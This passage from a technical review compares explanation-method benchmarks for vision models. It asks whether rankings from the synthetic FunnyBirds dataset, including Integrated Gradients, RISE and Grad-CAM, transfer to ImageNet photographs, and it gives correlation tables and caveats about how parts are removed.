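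The main experiment removed parts in two ways that differed from those used to produce the explanations. One filled the part's area by extending the surrounding pixels inward, and the other covered it with background texture. Averaged over the three networks, the correlation for the simple ranking fell from 0.91 to 0.32. The correlation for DECAF with nine stages fell less, from 0.79 to 0.41, and ended up higher than that of the simple ranking.

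The order of the parts therefore depends heavily on how they are removed, though some orders may still be better than others. The networks were not trained on birds with smeared or textured patches, so some of the disagreement may arise because these images are unfamiliar. To find out how much, an evaluator could train the networks on images with both kinds of removal and compare the orders again.

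The ranking of explanation methods may be less sensitive than the ranking of parts. In the 2023 results, converting the single deletion scores back to correlations gives averages of 0.39 for RISE, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients and 0.07 for Input×Gradient. With the held-out removals, the averages were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.02. The order is the same, but three methods are too few to be sure, and the second study gave RISE fewer masks.

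The same paper's evidence that models may not learn the intended rule comes from tables of forest data, not from birds. Lei You added two artificial yes-or-no features to the data, one meant to reverse the other's effect. In the relevant tests, random forests learned the reversal in 82 per cent of cases and small neural networks in 74 per cent. Logistic regression and two kinds of boosted decision trees almost never did, and in those models the effect disappeared when it should have reversed.

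Logistic regression could not represent the rule, because a plain linear model cannot let one feature reverse the effect of another. The boosted trees could have represented it but didn't learn it. An answer key based on the rule would have been wrong for all three models.

### From artificial birds to photographs

The results hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds and backgrounds. They give no scores, so it is hard to know how large a change they would have noticed. The experiment also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. A textured bird on a photographic background still has five separate parts, and the background still carries no information about the bird's species, though it often does in real photographs.

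FunnyBirds also argues that many of its findings confirm earlier work and so appear to translate well to real data. This is weak support because much of that work used the flawed metrics that FunnyBirds was meant to improve on. Agreement with earlier work can also make an error harder to spot. For example, ProtoPNet's low single deletion score seemed to fit earlier findings about its prototypes until Opłatek and colleagues found the error in the code.

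Their practical advice is more cautious, comparing the benchmark to a controlled laboratory experiment that doesn't fully represent natural images and recommending its use alongside tests on photographs. *ConEx* does this, combining FunnyBirds with tests on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and dogs. Gallée and colleagues likewise warn that, for the meaning of the attributes, results on their artificial lung nodules don't transfer directly to real scans.

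Evaluators can measure how realistic synthetic data are when the data are tables of numbers. Liu and colleagues imitated a wine-quality dataset by copying its features' averages and correlations. They then measured how much the synthetic and real distributions differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The difference averaged 0.20 across the features and was 0.23 for the quality ratings. They still expect a gap between synthetic and real data, and describe a trade-off between realism and knowing the ground truth. Copying averages and correlations would not be enough to imitate photographs of birds.

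A year after creating FunnyBirds, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) developed a similar test for photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each ImageNet photograph into a grid of 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit. They then calculated the rank correlation between these drops and each patch's importance in the attribution map.

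The experimenters trained the networks further with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that blank patches would be familiar. The patch's random position gave no clue to the class. The extra training raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. When the experimenters removed the patch whose loss did the most damage in each image, accuracy was 54.0 per cent with the extra training and 41.9 per cent without it.

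This benchmark has more thorough evidence of repeatability than FunnyBirds. The rankings of methods from five training runs correlated with one another at 0.996 or higher. Replacing the blank patches with noise or a blurred image gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90.

The paper also gives single deletion scores on FunnyBirds for the same methods, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows seven of the 19 methods. All scores are rank correlations, and each method's place among the 19 is in parentheses.

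| Method on ResNet-50 | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference image | 0.17 (1st) | 0.20 (5th) |
| RISE | 0.15 (2nd) | 0.13 (7th) |
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference image | 0.12 (3rd) | 0.26 (1st) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 (joint 5th) | 0.24 (joint 2nd) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.09 (10th) | 0.07 (15th) |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.05 (13th) | 0.11 (10th) |
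| Plain gradient | 0.03 (15th) | 0.13 (8th) |

Across all 19 methods, the FunnyBirds and ImageNet rankings have a correlation of about 0.67. The six best methods on ImageNet are all in the top eight on FunnyBirds, and the same two methods come last on both. The agreement may look stronger than it is because many of the methods are similar, such as five versions of Grad-CAM. But several methods with adjacent ranks on FunnyBirds have scores so close that retraining the network could change their order, so the correlation would be below 1 even if the underlying rankings matched perfectly.

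Lei You's results allow a second comparison, which shows much weaker agreement. For nine general-purpose methods averaged over three networks, the correlation between the bird and ImageNet rankings is about 0.15. Five of the nine hold the same place in both rankings. The low correlation comes from the other four. Two versions of RISE do much better on birds, while DeepLIFT and the noise-reference version of Integrated Gradients do much better on ImageNet. With so few methods, a few changes in rank can change the correlation a lot. The test also removed bird parts by inpainting or texture, so the two rankings differ in more than the type of image.

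Some specific findings hold on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. Raw Integrated Gradients values rank better than their absolute values, and BagNet and the B-cos network beat every general method tested on ResNet-50. The best reference image for Integrated Gradients does not transfer. Both studies found that a black image works better on birds and random noise works better on photographs, so using FunnyBirds to choose this setting would give the wrong one for ImageNet. Most general methods rank parts better on the vision transformer than on ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds, but they generally do worse on the transformer in ImageNet.

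Part of the mismatch may come from comparing bird parts with square patches, which can cut through an object or contain only sky. PartImageNet is closer to FunnyBirds because its photographs have outlined object parts. Lei You found that RISE and Integrated Gradients scored almost equally on PartImageNet (0.30 and 0.29), much as they did on FunnyBirds, whereas Integrated Gradients was clearly ahead on the ImageNet patches. This is only one pair of methods, but it suggests that the choice of regions affects the results, as well as the realism of the image.

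These comparisons all test how well methods rank regions by importance. They don't show whether results on covering a sufficient set or avoiding irrelevant parts carry over to photographs, because ordinary photographs don't come with either labeled. Yang and Kim's images, made by pasting objects into photographed scenes, could help test distractibility. Evaluators could paste several small objects into each scene, remove them one at a time to confirm that the scene network ignores them, and count how many an explanation includes. If the methods ranked in roughly the same order as on FunnyBirds, that would be direct evidence that distractibility scores transfer.
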